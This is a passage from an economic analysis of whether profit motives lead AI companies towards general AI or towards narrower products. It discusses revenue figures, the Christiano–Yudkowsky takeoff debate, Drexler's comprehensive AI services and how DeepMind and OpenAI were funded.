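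The figures also do not show that revenue covers the cost of the next model. Ten days after Friar's post, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Altman citing reports that OpenAI had committed to more than $1 trillion of spending without yet making a profit. Revenue can help fund the next model even if it falls short of costs, but investors are then paying for much of that model and must have their own reasons for doing so.

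*OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Friar also sees a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies are getting from it. In her January post, she accordingly makes practical adoption OpenAI's priority for the year. If customers are not yet using the AI capabilities they already have, helping them do so may be the quickest way to earn more, and a more general model could wait. OpenAI also earns money from advertising and commerce, neither of which obviously requires AGI.

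By August, Friar had added another step to the loop. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that product use produces "learning" that helps OpenAI improve the whole system, including its chips and data centres as well as its models. The main news in that post was Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom inference chip. OpenAI reported that the chip had produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with. Cheaper inference improves OpenAI's finances, but whether it brings AGI closer depends on what the company does with the savings.

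Anthropic's stated reason for selling products resembles the one OpenAI gave in 2019. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes commercial success as central to the company's mission, because it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Like Brockman, Anthropic adds that it should be willing to give up commercial success when the mission requires it. Both companies present revenue as a means to something they already wanted, so by their own account, revenue is more a way to fund the research than a reason to do it. Revenue may become a stronger motive as a company grows, because its staff, investors and long contracts for computing power all depend on sales continuing to rise.

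### Human work as the largest market

The companies' statements are hard to separate from their interest in attracting customers and capital. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a more independent argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They were responding to the popular idea that AI will matter mainly by speeding up science, an idea they find in the writings and interviews of Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

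Erdil and Barnett begin with research's current contribution to growth. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research funded by private companies. Adding publicly funded research brings the figure to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the total. Most of the rest came from investment in buildings and equipment, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. By Erdil and Barnett's estimate, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more research, and the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

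The intuitive version of the argument is that anyone who wants to produce the most economic value should automate the work the economy now spends the most on. Erdil and Barnett therefore suspect that AI companies will make more money from agents that browse the internet, use office software and do standard white-collar tasks than from models at the level of a Nobel laureate that assist researchers in biology or medicine.

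One objection is that these figures understate the value of research, because so much of its benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research were responsible for all the productivity growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital, 1% more research would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. The objection also matters less for a company deciding what to build, because the company cares about the benefits it can charge for and, as Arrow explained, it cannot charge for these spillovers.

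On this view, automating ordinary work leads to general ability partly because a single job involves many kinds of tasks. Erdil and Barnett examined a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six, such as writing articles or grant applications, could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was in that group. The others required work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. The classification is their own rough judgement, but it illustrates why a system that only reasons well cannot take over even a job that seems to consist of reasoning. The system would also have to use computers and equipment, work with other people and keep a long project on track, and those abilities would be useful in many other jobs.

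Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, opposes AGI and reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that companies want systems that can replace workers because replacing workers brings the largest returns. As a rough illustration, a tool that makes an employee on $60,000 a year 5% more productive is worth about $3,000 a year to the employer, while a system that does the whole job could be worth up to $60,000. Automating the last few tasks in a job may therefore be worth more to the seller than automating all the earlier ones, which gives the seller a reason to build systems that can do the whole job.

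This is the best argument for the first view because it does not depend on anyone's mission, but it has some weaknesses. The total wage bill is an upper limit on what customers might pay, and competition between developers could push the price of automated work down towards the cost of running it. Erdil and Barnett show that the market for ordinary work is large, but not that one general system is the cheapest way to serve it. A company might do better with separate products for accounting, customer service and programming. The market may also lead companies towards a different kind of AGI from the one OpenAI described in 2019, which was supposed to combine the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Erdil and Barnett think there is more money in automating office work.

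AGI may also take a long time to build. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Erdil notes that most people would consider this aggressive, but it is much slower than the two or three years he attributes to Amodei for AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything. If Erdil is right, early profits matter a great deal, because few investors will wait 20 years for their first return. If AGI were only two or three years away, investors could fund all the work in the hope of profiting from AGI itself.

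### Must profitable systems come first?

The first view also assumes that companies will have something worth selling at every stage. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether slightly weaker and already lucrative systems must come before AGI. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. The question was central to their dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. They cared about takeoff mainly because it affects how much warning people will get.

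Christiano set out the gradual view in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a merely very powerful one, which will already be transforming the economy. His reasoning was partly about investment. If a developer can raise enough money to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier another developer could almost certainly have justified spending half as much on a system capable only of transforming the world, because half a year of profits from it would be enormous. Competition should therefore lead companies to build the intermediate systems first. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his summary of the dispute, that Christiano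 still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In 2021 the two men argued about it at length in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not just slower versions of it. Yudkowsky knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example was that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery humans have, but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

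Christiano replied to the last example that evolution had selected for survival and reproduction, not for making chimpanzees useful, so the ability to build rockets could appear suddenly as a by-product. He argued that AI developers do try to make their systems useful, and if general ability is valuable they will build it in as early as they can, even when doing so is slower or more expensive. Yudkowsky thought this explained too little, because the human case still showed that a small change in design could unlock a very wide range of abilities at once, whatever evolution had been selecting for.

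Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which improved on earlier programs by a wide margin. Yudkowsky saw this as a break in the trend. Christiano attributed most of the jump to money, because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected such jumps to become rare once developers were spending huge sums, since they would already have found the easy improvements. He would have been very surprised if a company spent $1 billion and was suddenly earning $100 billion a year.

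Yudkowsky had another, economic reason to doubt that precursors would earn much before AGI arrived: companies need permission to sell many of the products that could make them rich. A vaccine, for example, may take a day to design but years to get approved. He imagined a company whose technology could both drive a car safely and end the world, and the world ending a few years before the car would have been approved. He expected a deliberate AGI project to succeed with a research prototype far more advanced than anything on the market. He allowed that developers might make good money along the way in a lightly regulated business, such as programming tools or artificial companions, but didn't think this would change the outcome.

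If Christiano is right, customers may pay for every stage, and ordinary commercial ambition could be enough to reach AGI. On Yudkowsky's view, the final stage will bring in little money until it succeeds, so whoever pays for it will need some other reason to do so. Profits from earlier products could still supply the cash.

Later events support Christiano's narrower point that AI short of AGI can earn a lot of money, at least for those who accept that today's models are precursors to AGI. In 2021 he suggested that OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model, might start at less than $10 million a year and then roughly double its income annually. On Friar's figures, OpenAI's total revenue about tripled in 2024 and more than tripled in 2025. That is faster than his guess for Codex, but it is the steady exponential growth he had in mind. However, annual figures that begin in 2023 would not show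 a sudden jump when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

In 2023, Christiano tried to work out how much AI revenue should change people's minds about takeoff speed. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think annual AI revenue will stop somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before it happens, with each of the six tenfold increases in that range equally likely to contain the stopping point. Reaching $1 billion takes two of those increases, so they would have given revenue a two-thirds chance of getting that far, while people with the gradual view expected it to. Revenue of $1 billion therefore favours the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's $20 billion run rate in 2025 would raise the factor to about 2.2, and $100 billion to 3.

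The calculation works only if people who expect a fast takeoff hold this spread of guesses about revenue, and many do not. Someone who thinks language models will never become AGI can expect them to earn as much as the internet industry and still expect AGI to arrive suddenly from a different technique. Translation alone was already a business worth tens of billions of dollars a year, so people could predict that AI revenue would pass $1 billion without a theory of takeoff.

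Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one of the few questions for which both gave probabilities. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is evidence that abilities can arrive sooner than a careful reader of trends expects, but it has little to do with revenue. Christiano had said such a result might well come long before any massive economic effect.

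Events between 2023 and 2026 cannot settle the main question, which is about the final period before AGI. Progress on the nuclear pile also seemed gradual until the reaction became self-sustaining.

### A forecast from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected rising AI revenue to lead companies to spend far more on chips, data centres and power, and he gave dates and amounts for both the revenue and the spending.

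He noted reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. By a similar extrapolation, which he called naive, a large technology company such as Microsoft or Google might have a $100 billion run rate from AI by the middle of 2026. He projected that annual worldwide investment in AI would grow from roughly $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026.

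The first revenue forecast was a little early. Friar puts OpenAI's run rate at $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. If those are year-end figures and growth was steady, the run rate passed $10 billion around the middle of 2025 and was doubling about every seven months. The $100 billion forecast is harder to check, because the large technology companies mix AI revenue with income from cloud computing, search and office software. OpenAI itself was far below $100 billion and would have had to grow fivefold in six months to reach it by mid-2026.

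Spending, however, has grown faster than Aschenbrenner projected. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned more than $500 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. Some of that is for purposes other than AI, but his figure was meant to cover the whole world. Companies did spend enormous sums, as he predicted, but they did not wait for revenue to reach the level he thought would persuade them. Much of the money must have come from businesses that were profitable before the AI boom, or from investors acting on what they expected AI to earn later.

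## The view that profit leads companies towards narrower products

Companies that spend so much more than they earn eventually have to recover the money from customers, and very few customers ask for general intelligence. A hospital wants accurate notes of its consultations, and a retailer wants software that handles refunds correctly and costs less than a call centre. On the second of the three views, a company that follows its customers will have its engineers make products more reliable, cheaper and better suited to particular tasks, and will drop research that won't lead to anything it can sell for years.

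A boom in AI could have this effect under the decision rule. Suppose, as before, that the general programme costs $10 billion and AGI would be worth $500 billion to the company. The boom brings in $6 billion from the general model, but it also raises the value of the best specialised product, after costs, from $1 billion to $8 billion. The company should now choose the general programme only if doing so adds at least 2.4 percentage points to the chance of winning, up from 2.2 points when the general model earned nothing. The company therefore has slightly less reason to pursue AGI, even though AI has become far more profitable.

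Customers may also be indifferent to much of what developers count as progress. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Who Asked For This?* (2026) that most people don't care how GPT-5.5 compares with Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, and want to hear about a product that will noticeably improve their lives. He is writing about ordinary consumers, though, and a software company choosing between the two models may care a lot about that test.

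### What customers pay for

In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies were already shifting towards products in 2024. They write that ChatGPT's success misled developers about the market. People found so many uses for it that OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on models and neglected products. OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT and eight to release one for Android. Google and Microsoft made the opposite mistake by hurriedly adding AI to everything they sold. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all four companies thought a model's generality meant they did not need to find out what people wanted.

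Narayanan and Kapoor list five obstacles to selling AI to consumers: cost, reliability, privacy, security and interface design. Reliability matters most for the question of specialisation, because they regard it as partly separate from capability. A system that books the right holiday 90% of the time is capable of booking holidays, but nobody will use it. They also think the techniques that get a system to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%.

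Longer jobs require the system to be more reliable at each step. If it gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job only 35% of the time. To complete the job 90% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99% of the time, which means making a tenth as many errors. This improvement may not give the system any new ability, but the customer may value the added reliability more than any new ability.

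Lower prices can help, since a cheap model can attempt the same task many times. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the cost of a given level of capability fell more than a hundredfold in 18 months. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of two will succeed 99% of the time. But the system has to be able to identify the successful attempt. A programmer's automated tests can often do this, whereas a mistake in a flight booking may go unnoticed until the traveller reaches the airport. This is probably one reason programming became an early market for AI that does long tasks by itself.

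None of this shows that companies will stop improving general models. Narayanan and Kapoor's further reading includes Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, on building single-purpose software with general-purpose language models. A company that works this way might sell 50 specialised products and train one model for all of them, so every sale would help pay for a general model. A company is evidence for the second view only if it specialises its research as well as its products.

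People who complain that AI companies have lost their ideals often miss this difference. In a March 2025 column in the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson notes that DeepMind had removed material about health research and new forms of energy from its website and given prominence to Gemini, Google's main AI model. She attributes the change to commercial pressure, and she may be right. But Gemini is a general-purpose model, while research on a particular disease or energy source is much narrower. Olson would prefer companies to adopt narrower goals, such as reducing errors in medical diagnosis by 30%, but she doesn't expect the market to push them to do so.

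### Slow adoption and "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor later placed the turn to products within a broader theory, "AI as normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they expect AI to affect the world as electricity and other powerful technologies did. In their account, a new method has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time, and a better model does little to shorten the later ones. As an example, Narayanan's slides on the theory, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

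Narayanan and Kapoor cite OpenAI as a company that understood this with GPT-5. They consider the model a success because it let ChatGPT choose automatically between a quick answer and a slower "thinking" model, although its release in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a leap in ability. Hardly anyone had been using the thinking models nearly a year after they first came out, and GPT-5 increased their use dramatically. OpenAI has also sent engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on advice about pesticides. Friar made practical adoption the company's priority for 2026.

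Slow adoption weakens the case for AGI research under the decision rule. Suppose AGI would be worth $500 billion to a company if customers adopted it at once, but hospitals, banks and governments take ten years to reorganise themselves around it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the delay cuts its present value to $193 billion. With no early product, research must then raise the chance of winning by at least 5.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, up from 2.2. Selling help with adoption, which brings in money this year, becomes more attractive by comparison.

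But the theory does not predict that research will slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. In his slides, Narayanan also describes a feedback loop between adoption and innovation. He says AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If he is right, a company gets the experience it needs for further progress by selling products. This would be a slower version of the first view if what a system learns on the job is useful elsewhere, which is a technical question for later.

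*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as describing continuous progress from today's systems to something very like AGI over the next few decades. It accepts this gradual path but argues that "normal" is the wrong word if machines can eventually replace people in most kinds of work. On this interpretation, the second view is much weaker, because companies would reach AGI simply by making one useful product after another.

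Another reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike its predecessors. Its author suspects that the effects may be gradual only at first. The logic is fair, but a company has to decide during the gradual period, while its customers are still adapting.

Scott Alexander replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may not hold for AI that improves AI. They answer that a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or a customer's old computers. If so, the first company to build AGI will face the same delays as everybody else. But if Alexander is right, a company might do better to automate its own research, which needs nobody else's permission, than to spend years helping farmers and insurers use its present model.

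### Services or agents?

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that customers would value AGI much even if it were available. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability. To meet the full range of demand, developers need a good way of producing new services, and Drexler expects AI to do more and more of this work too. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, a growing range of systems that together can do almost anything, including build new systems.

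Drexler uses "AGI" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a single agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world. He finds the practical incentives for building one "surprisingly weak", mainly because it would have to contain everything that the collection of services contains and would be harder to manage. Engineers can test, replace and reuse separate components, compare rival ones, and use one to check another. The more carefully they optimise a component for a task, the less time and computing power it will use on anything else.

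Drexler also argues that learning works better when it takes place outside the product. A thousand self-driving cars that send their data to one development centre gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as much. The developer can test an update before sending it to all the cars. A car that learned alone and rewrote its own software would improve more slowly and be much harder to trust.

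Three years earlier, the independent writer Gwern Branwen had argued almost the reverse in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI supplies information and leaves the decision to a person, while an agent AI acts on its own. Branwen expected agents to outcompete tools, partly because waiting for a person to approve every step takes time and money, so a company that keeps the person will lose to one that doesn't. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database or run another program.

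The products of 2025 and 2026 have mostly supported Branwen's view of what customers would buy. Anthropic's Claude Code writes, runs and corrects software, and its Claude Cowork does multi-step office tasks. S&P Global (2026) noted that both had quickly attracted the industry's interest. In November 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Claude Code had helped Brex, a corporate card company, write 80% of a new codebase. The site also reported that Silicon Valley had come to see AI coding companies as some of the most lucrative start-ups in technology. Developers have clearly found buyers for AI that acts, though the Brex figure does not measure profit and "lucrative" is the opinion of investors. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, says that making AI agentic makes business sense because users want it. Its writers oppose this development,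 so they have no reason to advertise it.

Branwen's second reason has also held up well. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error and tries again uses actions to reach a better answer. However, the model inside the agent still gets much of its general knowledge from predicting text, which involves no choice of action.

Drexler can reply that his range of services explicitly includes stable agents with bounded tasks. Claude Code resembles these more than it resembles a self-modifying agent with its own aims. He also gets support from S&P Global's observation that most deployed systems do not change their internal parameters while people use them, and that what users take for learning is usually the model's response to material in the prompt. Companies still keep development separate from the product, as he recommended. A RAND analysis of the economics of AI contrasts a world of purely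 assistive tools with one in which agents work at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. Present products fall between the two, so nobody has yet tested whether customers would pay for the kind of AGI that Drexler doubted they wanted.

Drexler was less accurate about where generality would come from. He expected developers to combine specialised parts, so that a car with a conversational interface would have separate components for vision, planning, speech and language. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his update of the theory, he says he has to account for models such as GPT-4, which handles pictures as well as text. A single component now provides much of the breadth. Developers still surround it with other software, but they can sell it for thousands of bounded tasks, and improving it improves many services at once.

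Even if Drexler is right about everything else, his argument gives only limited support to the second view. He says that the "comprehensive" in his theory is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI, and his full range of services, taken as one system, would meet the definition of AGI used here. He also concedes that anyone with such services could use them to build self-directed AGI, and that somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it, since so many people want it done. Commercial demand would then have paid for everything needed to build self-directed AGI, and people with other motives would build it.

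### How one success can starve the alternatives

Profit could also delay AGI by attracting companies to the wrong method. When one approach succeeds, it draws money, chips and researchers away from the others, an effect called crowding out. This can happen even if the successful approach is broad and the companies using it want AGI.

Suppose a new kind of AI would cost a company $1 billion to pursue, would yield no early product, and would be worth $50 billion to the company if it led to AGI. If the researchers who would work on it could instead earn the company $100 million on something else, the idea is worth trying only if it adds at least 2.2 percentage points to the chance of AGI. If language models then become so profitable that the same researchers could earn $2 billion by improving them, the idea has to add at least 6 points, although it is as promising as before. Researchers also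 follow one another for reasons of reputation. Narayanan's slides list "herding" as the factor that limits how fast new methods appear.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known accusation of this kind in a June 2024 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, through secrecy and hype. Four years earlier, he said, laboratories had published their best results, but they stopped after OpenAI's success. Language models, which he thought led away from AGI, had also "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and new resources were going to them instead of to other ideas.

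The two reasons, secrecy and hype, involve different incentives. A company that hides a discovery can keep more of its value, so secrecy gives the company more reason to do research, but outsiders who would have built on the discovery lose the chance to do so. Hype leads people to choose not to work on other ideas, even though they are free to.

Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay is hard to assess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had failed. The boom has probably also helped other approaches in some ways, by paying for better chips and training many new researchers. Whether there was any delay depends on whether language models lead away from AGI, and Chollet's evidence for that has weakened. It came largely from ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require only the knowledge of a four-year-old but that he designed to be unlike anything a model could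 have memorised. Language models did badly on them in 2024, and methods that search for a short program to solve each puzzle did better. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a set of notes on the interview, he said that existing methods had reached a plateau.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on Chollet's original puzzles, using a great deal of computing power. The second and third versions of the test were much harder for models when those versions first came out. Chollet can still question how models solve the puzzles. The Effective Altruism Forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises an August 2024 talk in which he attributed earlier gains to superficial and brittle fixes. But anyone who now says that language models delayed AGI has to explain why one passed a test meant to expose their limits.

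### Researchers who left

Departures from large companies are a more direct sign of crowding out, if the people left because they could not do their research there. In the most prominent case, Yann LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, five as founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*). His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), aims to build "world models", which would understand physics, remember and plan instead of only predicting the next word (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, excluding the new money (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

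LeCun has argued publicly for years that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, though he is not a neutral judge of them now that investors have put $1 billion into his alternative. His farewell post does not settle whether Meta's product plans drove him out. In it he praised FAIR's influence on Meta and the whole field, and said that Meta would be a partner of his new company. But people who leave on good terms and want their old employer's cooperation don't usually publish their complaints.

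Accounts of OpenAI also call for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had been hiring many OpenAI employees who cared more about AGI and felt out of place as OpenAI turned to products, but they gave no names or numbers. They also interpreted the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and soon took him back, as fundamentally a dispute about the turn to products, although it also involved the board's trust in Altman.

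Explaining his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike had helped lead the company's research on controlling AI much more capable than people. His account is first-hand, but it gives only one side of a conflict over resources. It also concerns safety research, which a company might neglect whether it was pursuing products or AGI. Leike went to Anthropic, which now sells Claude Code. His departure and those that Narayanan and Kapoor describe seem to have moved ambitious researchers from one product company to another, without necessarily reducing the amount of AGI research.

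LeCun's case differs because he took a different method with him. Investors gave $1 billion to a company less than three months old that promised to replace the dominant technology, which is evidence against the strongest claims about crowding out. They may even have paid more because language models had shown how valuable AI could be. Still, the sum is modest by the industry's standards, since Microsoft alone had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2025.

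### Routes with little to sell

How much the incentive matters depends on which route leads to AGI. Companies can sell a language model at every stage, because a slightly better one is immediately useful. Brain emulation, at the other extreme, would require scanning a brain in fine detail, working out how its cells are connected and behave, and running the whole thing as software. Scanning equipment and maps of brain tissue have some scientific buyers, but a partial emulation can't do office work. Cognitive architectures, which combine separate systems for memory, reasoning and learning according to a theory of how minds work, fall between the two. Their designers have found some commercial uses, but far fewer than developers of language models have.

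Early profit can therefore determine which route a company takes, even if it is a poor guide to which route is best. Suppose two programmes each cost $10 billion and have a 2% chance of leading to an AGI worth $500 billion, but one earns $6 billion along the way and the other earns nothing. After costs, the first has an expected value of $6 billion and the second has an expected value of zero, so the company will choose the first. It will switch to the second only if that programme's chance of success is above 3.2%. At 3%, the second would be 50% more likely to succeed than the first, but the company would still reject it. Naudé and Dimitri's intermediate prize has the same effect when only one of the competing methods can win it.

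Governments have paid for much of the work closest to brain emulation, generally for other purposes. The European Union was the main funder of the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and served neuroscience and medicine as well as computing. In the United States, the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded MICrONS because it hoped that the brain's methods would improve machine learning. MICrONS researchers published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025. The US government thus paid for a possible input to AI long before any company could sell the result. Research grants, many from US military agencies, have also supported Soar, a cognitive architecture under development since the 1980s.

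World models have attracted more private money, probably because investors can imagine selling them before they amount to AGI. Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup* lists Toyota, Samsung, Nvidia and the French industrial group Marcel Dassault among AMI's backers. Companies that make cars, electronics and aircraft could use AI that understands physical objects, even if it never becomes generally intelligent.

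## The view that companies pursue AGI whatever early products earn

Other investors have paid for research that offered them nothing to use or sell along the way. On the third view, people decide to build AGI first and then look for money. It can come from products, donations, share sales or the profits of an unrelated business, so if a product fails, the company will turn to one of the other sources.

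The decision rule is consistent with this view if V is large enough. With AGI worth $5 trillion to the company, $6 billion of near-term profit lowers p* only from 0.22% to 0.1%, and hardly any manager could tell those two chances apart. Founders may also want to be first for non-financial reasons, as Naudé and Dimitri's teams do. A laboratory funded by donations does not have to break even.

Rivalry can be a motive for pursuing AGI before there is anything to sell. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose an AI laboratory. He thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, quotes the email in *AI Generated Business*, his 2024 report for the AI Now Institute.

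### OpenAI's search for capital

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In early 2017, by OpenAI's account, its leaders tried to calculate how much computing power AGI might need and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. A budget of $2 billion would have been more than 50 times Musk's total contribution. The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise that much and attract staff, but Musk wanted to control it and the others refused. He left the board in 2018.

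OpenAI published that account in 2024, while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in showing that the mission required the money. Its actions at the time fit the account, though. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money (100 times for the first investors), with anything above that going to the non-profit. OpenAI said it would need to spend billions on cloud computing, supercomputers and talented people.

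Two months later, an interviewer asked Altman how the company would make money. He replied that "we have no idea", and that he had made investors a soft promise that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said that he really believed it. OpenAI did not sell access to GPT-3 until a year later, four and a half years after the company's launch.

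Merchant is more suspicious, arguing that OpenAI served its founders' business purposes from the start by holding back Google and giving Altman access to Musk's circle. He also suggests that OpenAI became a for-profit company to prepare for commercial products, and that its stated need for computing power was a pretext. Altman's 2019 answer counts against that suggestion, since Merchant sees no reason to doubt its honesty. Merchant also says that OpenAI began selling API access after ChatGPT, but the company had been selling it since 2020. He is right, though, that a non-profit can have commercial motives, and the investors clearly had expected profit in mind.

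Microsoft provided most of OpenAI's early capital: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, feared being left behind. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. IBM had given Microsoft its start in personal computers, and Microsoft later outgrew it. The email was read out at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI.

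In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft holds 27% and the non-profit foundation 26%, according to The Next Web. The change also removed the cap on investors' returns. An investor who had reached the cap would have gained nothing more from AGI, whereas shareholders now gain from every extra dollar, whether it comes from AGI or from advertisements in ChatGPT. The founders' reasons in 2015 are therefore a poor guide to what the owners would choose now if those reasons conflicted with profit.

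### DeepMind and the profits of advertising

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and for years afterwards DeepMind reported large losses, including about £470 million in 2018. In its accounts for 2019, DeepMind described its mission as solving intelligence by building programs that could learn to address any complex problem without being taught how. That year it lost £477 million on revenue of £266 million. Its staff alone cost £473 million, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed, according to City AM's *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time*.

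In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) reports that its revenue more than tripled to £826 million, while its expenses rose by 9%, from £717 million to £780 million. All its customers were Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development, so Alphabet owned both the buyer and the seller. If Alphabet had paid £500 million for the same work, DeepMind would have reported a loss of about £280 million, but Alphabet as a whole would have been no poorer, tax aside.

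The profit is weak evidence that the acquisition was paying off, although City AM took it as the first sign of that. The price was internal to the group, so the research may have been worth much more or much less to Google than it paid. DeepMind had also transferred its intellectual property to another group company in October 2019, which may partly explain why the group began to pay it more. The group kept paying DeepMind for research after DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023. In its 2024 accounts, DeepMind still described its business as research and development for other group companies, although its researchers were by then making Gemini, which Google sells to the public.

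DeepMind's losses are better evidence for this view than its profit. Alphabet paid for years of DeepMind's work on general intelligence, which brought in little from outside the group. It could afford this because it made about $40 billion in profit in 2020, mostly from advertising, and DeepMind's expenses were about a fortieth of that. Alphabet was in effect the kind of company Arrow had in mind, a corporation large enough to insure itself against the risks of research.

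Economists call the use of one business's profits to support another cross-subsidy. Meta can fund AGI research this way, since it made a profit of $62 billion in 2024, when about 98% of its revenue came from advertising. Such profit does not come from a precursor of AGI, so it is not part of π and falls outside Baum's definition of profit-research synergy. Like any past profit, it also does not explain why a company pursues AGI.

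Some AI research at Google and Meta pays for itself because better machine learning helps them choose which advertisements to show. Google also has a defensive reason to spend, because people who put their questions to a rival's chatbot do not see Google's advertisements. Google would have this reason even if Gemini never earned anything, but it depends on rivals' early products.

### A company with nothing to sell

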